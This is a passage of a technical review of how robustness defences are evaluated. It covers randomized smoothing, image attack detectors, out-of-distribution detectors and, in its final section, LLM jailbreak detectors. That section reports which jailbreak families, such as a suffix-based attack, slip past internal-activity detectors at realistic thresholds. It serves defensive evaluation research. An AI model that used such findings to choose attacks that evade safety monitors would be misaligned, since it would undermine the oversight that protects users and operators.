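The number of noisy copies can also differ between methods in the same table. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image, a tenth of what Cohen and colleagues used. With the same 0.1% chance of error, this lowers the limit on the certified radius to about 3.2σ. Their result at radius 3 uses σ = 1, so it is close to that limit. They suggest that their method does worse at large radii because the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original when an image is very noisy. The smaller number of copies may also contribute.

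### The case for choosing the best model at each radius

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of selection. It recommends reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, provided that the number of noisy copies and the allowed chance of error are fixed. The recommendation assumes that a developer first decides which radius matters and then looks for the best model at that radius. The paper also points out that researchers who certify networks without random noise already report results this way.

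Per-condition tuning is easier to defend in certified robustness than in most other evaluations, because a guarantee at radius 2 also covers every smaller change. A developer who chooses radius 2 can run σ = 1 without knowing what attack will arrive, and the number in the radius-2 column is what the deployed model will achieve. Jailbreak attacks can't be ordered by size in this way, because a filter setting that stops one type may do nothing against another.

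A developer who chooses the σ = 1 model for its 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 also gets 38% at radius 0.5, where the row of best results shows 49%, and 44% on ordinary images. A developer who hasn't settled on a radius needs to see how each model does at every radius, which the row of best results doesn't show.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the selection shows what a training method can do without penalizing it for one choice of σ. This is reasonable if every method gets the same number of candidates. Their ImageNet results list one model per noise level for both Cohen and colleagues' training and Salman and colleagues' training, which allows a fairer comparison than 24 models against three. The table below gives averages over radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, calculated from those results and Carlini and colleagues' appendix. For all three methods, σ = 1 has the highest average of any single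 noise level.

| Method | Best σ at each radius | σ = 1 throughout | Tuning gap | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 29.55 | 25.50 | 4.05 | 66.7 | 43.6 |
| Salman and colleagues | 36.35 | 29.40 | 6.95 | 65.3 | 40.3 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 42.00 | 33.65 | 8.35 | 82.8 | 60.0 |

(The first gap is 4.05 rather than 3.75 because these results have an extra decimal place.)

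The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so choosing σ separately for each radius doesn't mislead readers about which is best, but it does exaggerate how much better the newer methods are. Salman and colleagues' training leads Cohen and colleagues' by 6.8 points when each radius gets its own σ, but by only 3.9 points when both use σ = 1 at every radius. Much of the improvement is at small radii and comes from low-noise models, which a developer who needs protection at radius 2 or 3 can't use.

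The tuning gap is also larger for the newer methods. As the low-noise models improve, giving them up reduces accuracy more, so choosing a separate model for each attack strength matters more now than it did in 2019.

### The problem with average certified radius

Sun and colleagues recommend per-radius results partly because the main alternative, *average certified radius*, has serious flaws. It is the mean of the certified radii over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. It describes one model at one noise level, so it avoids combining several models in one table row, but it gives great weight to images that are already easy.

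The reason is that Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, the same amount as raising p from zero to 0.76 on a hard image. But the change to the hard image turns a wrong answer into a correct one, while the change to the easy image only makes a correct answer slightly more reliable.

Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. It is right about every image in one category, and no change to an image alters its answer. They compare it with a useful classifier that classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, on a test with two equally common categories and σ = 1.

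| Noisy copies per image | Always gives the same answer | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier wins with 50 copies, loses with 100 and wins again with 200. Above 200, it always wins.

Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customized the model and claimed a new record. Eight of them used average certified radius, and seven claimed the record without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

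CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1 show the effect on training. Cohen and colleagues' training gives an average certified radius of 0.534 and a clean accuracy of 51.5%. MACER, a later method that trains directly for larger radii, raises the average radius to 0.760 but lowers clean accuracy to 39.5%. To show how easily a researcher could exploit the measure, Sun and colleagues discarded the hard images partway through training and concentrated on the easy ones. Their average radius was 0.844, higher than that of any published method they compared, with a clean accuracy of 42.0%.

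Average certified radius is also higher at high noise levels. For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models, it rises from 0.476 at σ = 0.25 to 0.875 at σ = 1, while accuracy on clean images falls from 66.7% to 43.6%. Someone who chose a single model by average certified radius would pick the one that is least accurate on clean images.

These are good reasons to stop using the measure, but they don't require choosing a new model at each radius. Sun and colleagues avoid both problems in their own results by printing certified accuracy at every radius for every σ. They also suggest reporting the distribution of p over the test images. Readers can use this distribution to estimate the certified accuracy of one model at one noise level, for any radius and any number of noisy copies.

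Per-radius selection was therefore still a recommended practice in 2025, but it is less clear how common it is in 2026. Randomized smoothing remains in use. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) describes it as a scalable standard for certifying classifiers and extends it to models that predict a number. Researchers also still report average certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) adapts the classifier to the diffusion model's errors and claims records in both certified accuracy and average certified radius.

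### Choosing the noise level for each image

If different noise levels suit different images, a system could try to choose σ after seeing the image. Sun and colleagues encourage research on this approach because it would remove the need to pick one σ in advance. But the attacker controls the image, so they can influence the choice.

The guarantee compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered image, and both sets must have the same σ. If the system uses σ = 1 for the original and σ = 0.25 for the altered image, the certificate for the original does not cover the classifier used on the altered image.

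Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier outputs B between 0.9 and 1.1 and A everywhere else. At input 0 with σ = 1, about 95% of noisy copies are classified as A, so the certified radius is 1.66. An attacker then moves the input to 1, which is inside that radius. With σ = 1 the answer is still A, as certified. But if the system uses σ = 0.1 for the new input, about 68% of the noisy copies fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and the answer becomes B.

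In full-size images, even a tiny change in σ can cause this. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 color values. Random noise with σ = 0.50 on that many values has a total length of about 194, almost always within 1 or 2. With σ = 0.51, the length is about 198. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so a base classifier could answer A on nearly all of the first set and B on nearly all of the second. Real networks probably don't do this, but a guarantee that holds for any base classifier has to allow for it.

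Sun and colleagues write that early attempts to vary σ, including one by Alfarra and colleagues in 2022, usually broke the theoretical guarantee. They credit Súkeník and colleagues (2022) and Jeong and Shin (2024) with sound methods, but say there is still room for improvement.

A sound method has to account for every way the attacker could change the choice of σ. A simple option is to base that choice on a smoothed result. For example, the system could first try σ = 1 and return the top answer if more than half of the noisy copies agree on it. Otherwise, it would use the answer from σ = 0.25.

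If the first stage answers, the image keeps the full radius for σ = 1, because within that radius the same answer keeps its majority and the system never reaches the second stage. If the second stage answers, the system must guarantee both that the first stage would still not answer and that the second stage's answer would stay the same. Suppose the most common answer at σ = 1 gets 30% of the copies, and the answer at σ = 0.25 gets 99%. An attacker would have to move the image by at least 0.52 to give any answer a majority at σ = 1, and by at least 0.58 to change the answer at σ = 0.25. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52. In practice the system would have to estimate these shares from samples and allow for error in both stages. Rules that choose between separate networks need the same kind of guarantee.

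This rule still can't match the best result in every column. If more than half of the copies at σ = 1 give the same wrong answer, the system returns it, even when σ = 0.25 would have given the right one. But the rule is a single deployable configuration, so evaluators can measure clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius on the same system.

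## What happened when image defenses were tuned to a known attack?

Image defenses tuned to one known attack usually did worse against others, but the loss ranged from almost nothing to complete failure. One detector scored 96.8 out of 100 against an attack when researchers fitted it on examples of that attack. It scored 3.1 when they fitted it on a simpler attack instead, while guessing would score 50. A better detector lost about 3 points on average in the same comparison. In some cases, researchers recovered most of the loss by designing one configuration for all the attacks.

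### Feature squeezing

*Feature squeezing* is an early method for detecting adversarial images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reasoned that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. Their detector has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the probability it gives each category.
2. Simplify ("squeeze") a copy of the image and run the classifier on that.
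3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The total is 0 if they are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different category each time.
4. Flag the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

They tried three kinds of squeezer. One reduces the number of color levels, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, and the third (non-local means) averages similar patches of the image. Reducing the color levels removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, converting images to pure black and white exposed every image made by FGSM, an attack that changes all the pixels slightly, but only 55.6% of those made by one attack that changes few pixels. A 3×3 median filter exposed 88.9% of the images from that second attack and only 38.5% of the FGSM images.

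The test used eleven attacks, none designed with the defense in mind. Xu and colleagues made 100 images with each attack and tested on about half of them. They set every threshold using only harmless images, so that no more than 5% of the harmless images in the half not used for testing exceeded it.

One row of their results gives the best single squeezer for each attack. They call this "unrealistically optimistic" because the operator would have to know which attack was coming. Below it they give a joint detector, which runs two or three squeezers against every attack and uses the highest score. The table shows the percentage of successful attack images (those that fooled the classifier) that each approach caught.

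| Attack | MNIST, best single | MNIST, joint | CIFAR-10, best single | CIFAR-10, joint | ImageNet, best single | ImageNet, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 100 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 97.9 | 97.9 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| CW∞, next class | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| CW∞, least likely class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 71.7 | 77.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
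| CW2, next class | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 | 95.7 | 91.5 |
| CW2, least likely class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CW0, next class | 88.9 | 91.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| CW0, least likely class | 100 | 93.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JSMA, next class | 100 | 100 | 83.7 | 83.7 | – | – |
| JSMA, least likely class | 100 | 100 | 88.5 | 88.5 | – | – |
| Mean | 98.7 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
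| Harmless images flagged | – | 4.0 | – | 4.9 | – | 8.3 |

BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The CW attacks also search for small changes, measured in three ways, and JSMA changes only the most influential pixels. "Next class" and "least likely class" are the wrong answers the attacker wants the model to give.

The best-single columns are upper envelopes, because they use the best squeezer for each attack. On MNIST, the best squeezer for general use (black and white) averages 91.0%, which is 7.7 points below the envelope. The gap is 2.4 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, where a 2×2 median filter scores best or ties for best against all eleven attacks. A defender could therefore match the "unrealistically optimistic" row for CIFAR-10 by deploying that one filter.

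The joint detector has a higher average than the envelope on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is possible because the envelope is only guaranteed to match or beat the single squeezers it was built from. It uses one squeezer for each attack, while the joint detector can catch different images of the same attack with different squeezers. Against DeepFool on ImageNet, the median filter alone catches 71.4%, the non-local filter alone 54.8%, and the joint detector 78.6%. The joint detector has a higher threshold (1.21) than any of its three squeezers has alone (0.35, 1.04 and 1.15), so the extra detections must be images that the median filter missed and another squeezer caught.

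The joint detector needs a higher threshold because taking the highest of three scores also raises the scores of harmless images. This is why it does worse against one CW2 attack on ImageNet. The color filter caught 95.7% of those images with a threshold of 0.35, but in the joint detector its score has to exceed 1.21.

Counting the joint detector as one of the candidates reduces the tuning gap to 0.6 points on MNIST and 0.5 on ImageNet, and leaves it at zero on CIFAR-10. But with only about 50 test images per attack, each image counts for about 2 points, and the joint detector's lead over the envelope on CIFAR-10 comes from about five images. Xu and colleagues also tried several combinations and reported the best, which probably inflates the result slightly. On ImageNet, the joint detector flagged 8.3% of harmless images instead of the intended 5%, so part of its lead may come from flagging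 more images overall.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) then designed adaptive attacks that made small changes to the images and evaded both the individual squeezers and an early version of the joint detector. Xu and colleagues replied that the attack succeeded 68% of the time against their final MNIST detector, but only 1% of the time if no pixel could change by more than 30% of the brightness range.

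### Detectors fitted on examples of the attack

Feature squeezing needs no attack images to set its threshold, but some other detectors do. Researchers often fitted those detectors on examples of the same attack they were about to test.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, developed a detector of this kind. A neural network processes an image in layers, each producing a set of numbers called features. At several layers, the detector calculates the average features of each category in the training data and how much they vary. It then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest category average, relative to that variation (the Mahalanobis distance). It combines the layers' distances into one score, using weights from a simple classifier trained to separate normal images from attack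 images, so the weights depend on which attack the developer used.

Lee and colleagues tested two versions of each detector, one fitted on the attack they were testing and the other only on FGSM images. In both cases they used 10% of the images for fitting and the rest for testing, so neither version was tested on images used to fit it.

They reported the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector rates a random attack image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. The table gives averages over six classifiers (two network designs, each trained on three datasets). In each cell, the first number is for the detector fitted on the tested attack and the second is for the one fitted on FGSM.

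| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 98.6 → 97.9 | 88.1 → 80.8 | 91.9 → 90.4 | 92.9 → 89.7 |
| LID | 96.1 → 81.9 | 83.3 → 70.5 | 82.9 → 76.3 | 87.4 → 76.3 |
| KD+PU | 83.4 → 46.9 | 79.5 → 72.8 | 68.6 → 65.4 | 77.2 → 61.7 |

LID and KD+PU are older detectors. LID uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbors, and KD+PU combines the density of similar training images with the classifier's confidence.

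KD+PU's score fell from 96.8 to 3.1 on one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. A score that far below 50 means the detector nearly always rated normal images as more suspicious than BIM images. This is surprising, since BIM is only a repeated version of the attack the detector was trained on.

The Mahalanobis detector's scores fell little on average. The one large drop was against DeepFool on a classifier of house numbers, where the score fell from 95.7 to 72.2.

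Fitting each detector to each attack also made the methods look more alike than they were. The newer Mahalanobis detector led LID by 13.5 points when both had only FGSM examples, but by 5.4 points, less than half as much, when both had examples of the tested attack.

These losses may be larger than the true tuning gaps, because FGSM is a simple attack and a detector fitted on a mixture of attacks might do better against all of them.

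### Detectors tuned on the test outliers

The same problem arises in *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognizing images unlike anything in a classifier's training data, such as a picture of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a well-known detector called ODIN. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs by a number called the temperature and slightly changes the image, which tends to raise the classifier's confidence more on familiar images than on strange ones. It then flags any image whose confidence score is below a threshold.

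Liang and colleagues used an outlier dataset to choose the temperature, the size of the change and the threshold. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), they tried 21 sizes on an equal mixture of familiar images and outliers, and repeated the search for every outlier dataset, so each dataset in the benchmark had its own size.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning ODIN and their own detector first on the tested kind of outlier and then on FGSM images. The table shows the percentage of outliers that each detector flagged when it also flagged 5% of familiar images. The first three rows are for a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories), the classifier on which both detectors' detection rates fell most with FGSM tuning. The baseline flags images on which the classifier has low confidence, and its threshold is its only tunable setting.

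| Outliers | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on these outliers → on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on these outliers → on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 20.3 | 62.7 → 12.2 | 91.9 → 41.9 |
| Everyday objects (TinyImageNet) | 20.4 | 49.2 → 33.5 | 90.9 → 70.3 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.8 | 45.6 → 31.6 | 90.9 → 56.6 |
| Mean of all 18 combinations tested | 48.1 | 72.0 → 60.9 | 94.7 → 86.2 |

On house numbers, ODIN tuned on FGSM did worse than the baseline. Lee and colleagues remark that their detector, when tuned on FGSM, outperforms even ODIN tuned on the tested outliers. By this measure, that is true in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as the outliers.

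FGSM images differ in kind from photographs of unfamiliar things, so this comparison may be unusually hard on both detectors. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a fairer evaluation that uses three datasets. The evaluator trains a classifier on the first, tunes the detector to separate the first from the second, and tests whether it can separate the first from the third. This is repeated with every suitable combination of datasets, and the results are averaged. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) contrasts this protocol with the "one-vs-one" evaluation that most studies used, in which the tuning and test outliers come from the same dataset.

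Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations, with equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary classifier trained to separate familiar images from one set of outliers was almost perfect on more of the same outliers. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%. ODIN did best on large, realistic images but still averaged below 80%. In general, the usual evaluation inflated results most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

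The three-dataset test probably understates what a careful operator could achieve, because it allows only one dataset of outliers for tuning. Shafaei and colleagues advise operators to tune on the widest variety of outliers they can find. Even so, every score in their average comes from a detector that was fixed before it was tested on the outliers, as an operator's detector would be.

### Choosing how much noise to add

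Some defenses clean up an image before classifying it, and the developer has to decide how strongly to clean it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Its main setting is the diffusion time, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise).

Nie and colleagues proved that as the diffusion time increases, the noisy versions of attacked images become statistically more like the noisy versions of clean ones, which gradually removes the attack. But their upper limit on the difference between the cleaned image and the original also increases, because the noise destroys content that the diffusion model then has to guess. The best time is therefore long enough to remove the attack but short enough to preserve the image's content. They expect it to be short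 for most attacks, because adversarial changes are usually small. In one example with photographs of faces, a time of 0.3 was enough to remove changes of 16 brightness levels out of 255.

By the same reasoning, a larger change would need a longer time, which would damage more of the image. A developer who expects attacks of different sizes therefore has to choose a time, much as a developer using randomized smoothing has to choose a noise level.

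### Training settings for two kinds of attacker

The settings used to train a classifier can also favor one attack over another. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026) compared two attackers who can't see inside the model. A *transfer attacker* builds substitute models, designs an adversarial image that fools them and sends it to the real model. A *query attacker* sends many versions of an image to the real model and uses the model's responses to improve the next version. In these tests, it had 500 attempts per image.

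The learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, had the largest effects. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly at five of the 15 learning rates tested. The results are for a system that averages the outputs of three models, each trained on a separate share of the data.

| Learning rate | Ordinary images | Transfer attack | Query attack | Mean of the two attacks |
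|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 75 | 62 | 20 | 41 |
| 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 30 | 36 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 | 27.5 |
| 0.4 | 92 | 2 | 44 | 23 |
| Best for each attack | – | 66 | 48 | 57 |

Lowering the learning rate improved accuracy under transfer attacks from 2% to as much as 66%, while raising it improved accuracy under query attacks from 20% to as much as 48%. The best results for the two attacks average 57%, but no single learning rate averaged more than 49%, so the tuning gap is 8 points. With a single model instead of three, the best results were 49% against transfer attacks and 29% against query attacks. The model that scored 29% got every image wrong under the transfer attack.

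Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to how smoothly a model's errors change as its input changes. Higher learning rates tend to produce smoother models, and a query attacker has to change an image more to fool a smooth model. But the substitute models that transfer attackers build are usually smooth too, so an image that fools them is more likely to fool another smooth model.

The conflict also appeared on ImageNet, though the benefit against transfer attacks was smaller. The highest accuracy under the transfer attack was 21%, reached with a low learning rate that reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 56%. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, accuracy was 69% on ordinary images, 11% under the transfer attack and 34% under the query attack.

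Zimmer and Karame then looked for settings that work against both attackers. For each kind of system, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, aiming for high accuracy on ordinary images and a high score on whichever attack the system handled worse. The table compares the best CIFAR-10 results with those of adversarial training, the standard method of training on attacked images.

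| System | Ordinary images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven models, all trained on the full data | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five models with separate, similar shares of the data | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Three models with separate, dissimilar shares | 90 | 51 | 47 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Tuning for both attacks at once reduced performance fairly little. The five-model system scored 62% and 44% with the joint settings, compared with 69% and 47% with the best learning rate for each attack. The single model did slightly better with the joint settings, because the search could change all four settings together.

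Differences of a point or two mean little here, though, because four experiments with the same default settings on the single model gave accuracies of 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% under the query attack. Adversarial training's much larger lead is harder to dismiss. It beat every jointly tuned system against both attackers, although it can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

### Accuracy against every attack at once

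Using the worse of two attack results is stricter than averaging them, but it can still overstate a model's robustness because the attacks may succeed on different images. *Union accuracy*, the all-attacks figure given earlier for the digit classifiers, is the share of images on which the model withstands every attack.

Separate results for each attack don't determine the union accuracy. If a model scores 62% against one attack and 44% against another, its union accuracy could be from 6% to 44%. It is 44% if every image that survives the second attack also survives the first, and 6% if the failures overlap as little as possible. For the jointly trained digit classifier, the three scores of 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0% are consistent with any union accuracy from 0% to 62.7%. The measured figure was 58.4%, so the attacks mostly succeeded on the same images.

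Union accuracy is useful here because evaluators can't compute it by combining results from different models. Each specialist digit classifier, for example, did well against its own kind of attack but had a union accuracy close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to detectors. The joint feature-squeezing detector catches 83.8% of successful attack images on CIFAR-10 when each attack counts equally, but only 20.8% of those made with FGSM. It would therefore catch every successful attack on at most about 21% of images. An attacker who knew this would use FGSM, which is one of the oldest of the eleven attacks and among those that need the least computation.

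An average can still be the right measure if the mix of attacks is known and attackers don't adapt to the defense. Union accuracy also depends on which attacks the evaluators include. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so a model tested against two attacks may look better than an equally good model tested against five. Two union accuracies are comparable only if the attacks, their strengths and the number of attempts are the same.

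## Does a jailbreak detector keep its accuracy at one threshold?

A jailbreak detector usually doesn't keep its accuracy at one threshold. A detector set to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts can flag 12% to 27% of another at the same threshold. Even on the traffic the threshold was set for, the detector can catch nearly every jailbreak of one kind and almost none of another. Published scores often hide both problems, because researchers report a measure that needs no threshold or choose a new threshold for each test set. A new threshold can bring the false-positive rate back to its target, but it can't fix a detector that ranks attacks no higher than harmless messages.

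### From a score to a decision

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. Its score is usually the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. Other detectors compute a score from the internal activity of the chatbot they protect. In both cases, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages.

The *ROC curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can calculate it without choosing a threshold. But an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 5% will use only the leftmost twentieth of the curve. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would block too many harmless messages.

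Suppose every prompt in one attack family gets the same score, and 94% of harmless prompts score lower. The AUROC for that family is then 0.94. An operator who allows 5% false positives has to set the threshold above that score and catches none of the attacks, while one who allows 7% can catch them all. In general, a detector can have an AUROC as high as 1 − α and still catch nothing at a false-positive rate of α, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can miss every attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

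Researchers often calculate AUROC separately for each attack family. High values show that the detector usually scores attacks in each family above harmless prompts, but not that one threshold would catch every family. Akinrele and Gowda found that the prompt-injection detectors with the best threshold-free scores were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

### One threshold against twelve kinds of attack

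Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much AUROC can miss. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal activity (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity). For comparison, they added a fifth detector that measures only how improbable the text is. They ran each detector on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors.

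The thresholds were set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The same thresholds were then used on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. The detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, a second collection of real messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

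The small sample was not the main cause of the high rates. A threshold based on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but chance should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold with equally few ToxicChat prompts, it flagged fewer real messages than the Dolly threshold did. MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as built-in examples of harmless text, which may explain why Dolly prompts get unusually low scores.

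The researchers then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 real ToxicChat messages, separate from the 500 test messages. This brought false positives back to roughly 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. The table gives the linear probe's results in percent, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Chat model | Real messages flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
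|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

A developer whose harmless test prompts all came from Dolly could report that the probe catches 95% of attacks on Llama-2 with about 5% false positives. But an operator who wanted to block no more than 5% of real users' messages would catch 71% of the attacks.

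Results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The next table shows MTK with thresholds set on ToxicChat. These thresholds flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of the test messages. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the percentage of attacks caught. SAA puts a request in a fixed template and adds a misleading suffix, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, DrAttack splits the request into pieces, and PAIR has another language model refine the prompt.

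| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu translation | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
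| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-2, MTK has almost the same AUROC for SAA and PAIR, but it catches 11% of SAA prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts. The SAA prompts all score close together, near the top of the range for harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold raised false positives from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

That change in false positives is 11 of the 500 harmless test messages. The 11.4% is fragile because a different sample of messages could have moved the threshold far enough to change it. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish it from the result on Llama-3, where MTK consistently misses SAA. An operator might well accept 7.6% false positives to catch all of SAA. But a table that printed 100% for SAA beside a false-positive rate of 5.4% would combine results from two thresholds.

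The released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so the researchers built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK caught about as few of these as of the released prompts on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna. With the suffix removed, it caught 93.5% of the new prompts on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. The suffix seems to hide requests that MTK would otherwise recognize.

The detectors also fail on different attacks. On Llama-2, the linear probe catches 70.5% of attacks on average but only 0.2% of SAA. The improbable-text detector averages 25.2% but catches all of SAA. Using the improbable-text detector for SAA alone, and the probe for everything else, would raise the average to 78.8%. An operator could run both, but holding their combined false-positive rate to 5% would require stricter thresholds.

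With thresholds set for 1% false positives, no internal detector flagged more than 41.6% of attack prompts on average on any chat model, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. These figures include attack prompts that would not have obtained a harmful answer.

### The detector's built-in examples

Settings other than the threshold can also favor one attack over another. Some detectors compare each message with a stored set of examples, and the choice of examples changes which attacks they catch.

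MTK stores 1,600 prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the chat model, it sorts them by how close they are to the new prompt, finds the k nearest harmless examples and averages their positions in the list:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious examples that come before the j-th harmless one. If the list begins harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious, harmless, the three nearest harmless examples are in positions 1, 3 and 6, and r is 3.33. If no malicious examples came before these three, r would be 2. MTK then checks whether the sequence of r values across the layers looks unusual for a harmless prompt. On three of the four chat models, SAA prompts have fewer malicious examples nearby than ordinary harmless prompts do.

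Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks that they did not use for testing. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to give 5% false positives. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over three sets of examples, so the starting values differ from those above.

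| Chat model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: with SAA-like examples | Other eleven: original | Other eleven: control | Other eleven: with SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

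On Llama-3, the new examples raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100% and lowered average detection of the other families by about 6 points. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A developer who used the SAA-like examples when testing SAA on Llama-3, and the original examples for the other eleven families, would report an average of 80.3%. Using the better set for all twelve families gives an average of 75.0%. The tuning gap is therefore 5.3 points, even though both sets' thresholds are meant to flag the same share of harmless messages.

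The random seed also affects the results. MTK's released code fixes a seed for each chat model, which determines the stored examples, the attack prompts sampled for testing and part of the detector's fitting. When the researchers compared the released seeds with the results of 50 runs, the released seed ranked second by average AUROC for Llama-2 and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They do not infer why the developers chose those seeds, and they recommend reporting results over several sets of examples.

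Using a different seed for each chat model raises a concern about selection noise rather than per-condition tuning, since an operator knows which model is running. Average AUROC varied little between seeds, so seed selection has little effect on it, but detection of individual attacks varied much more. On Mistral, MTK caught from 0% to 100% of SAA prompts depending on the seed, with a median of 30.3%, and the released seed gives 100%. The range stayed the same when the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the stored examples.

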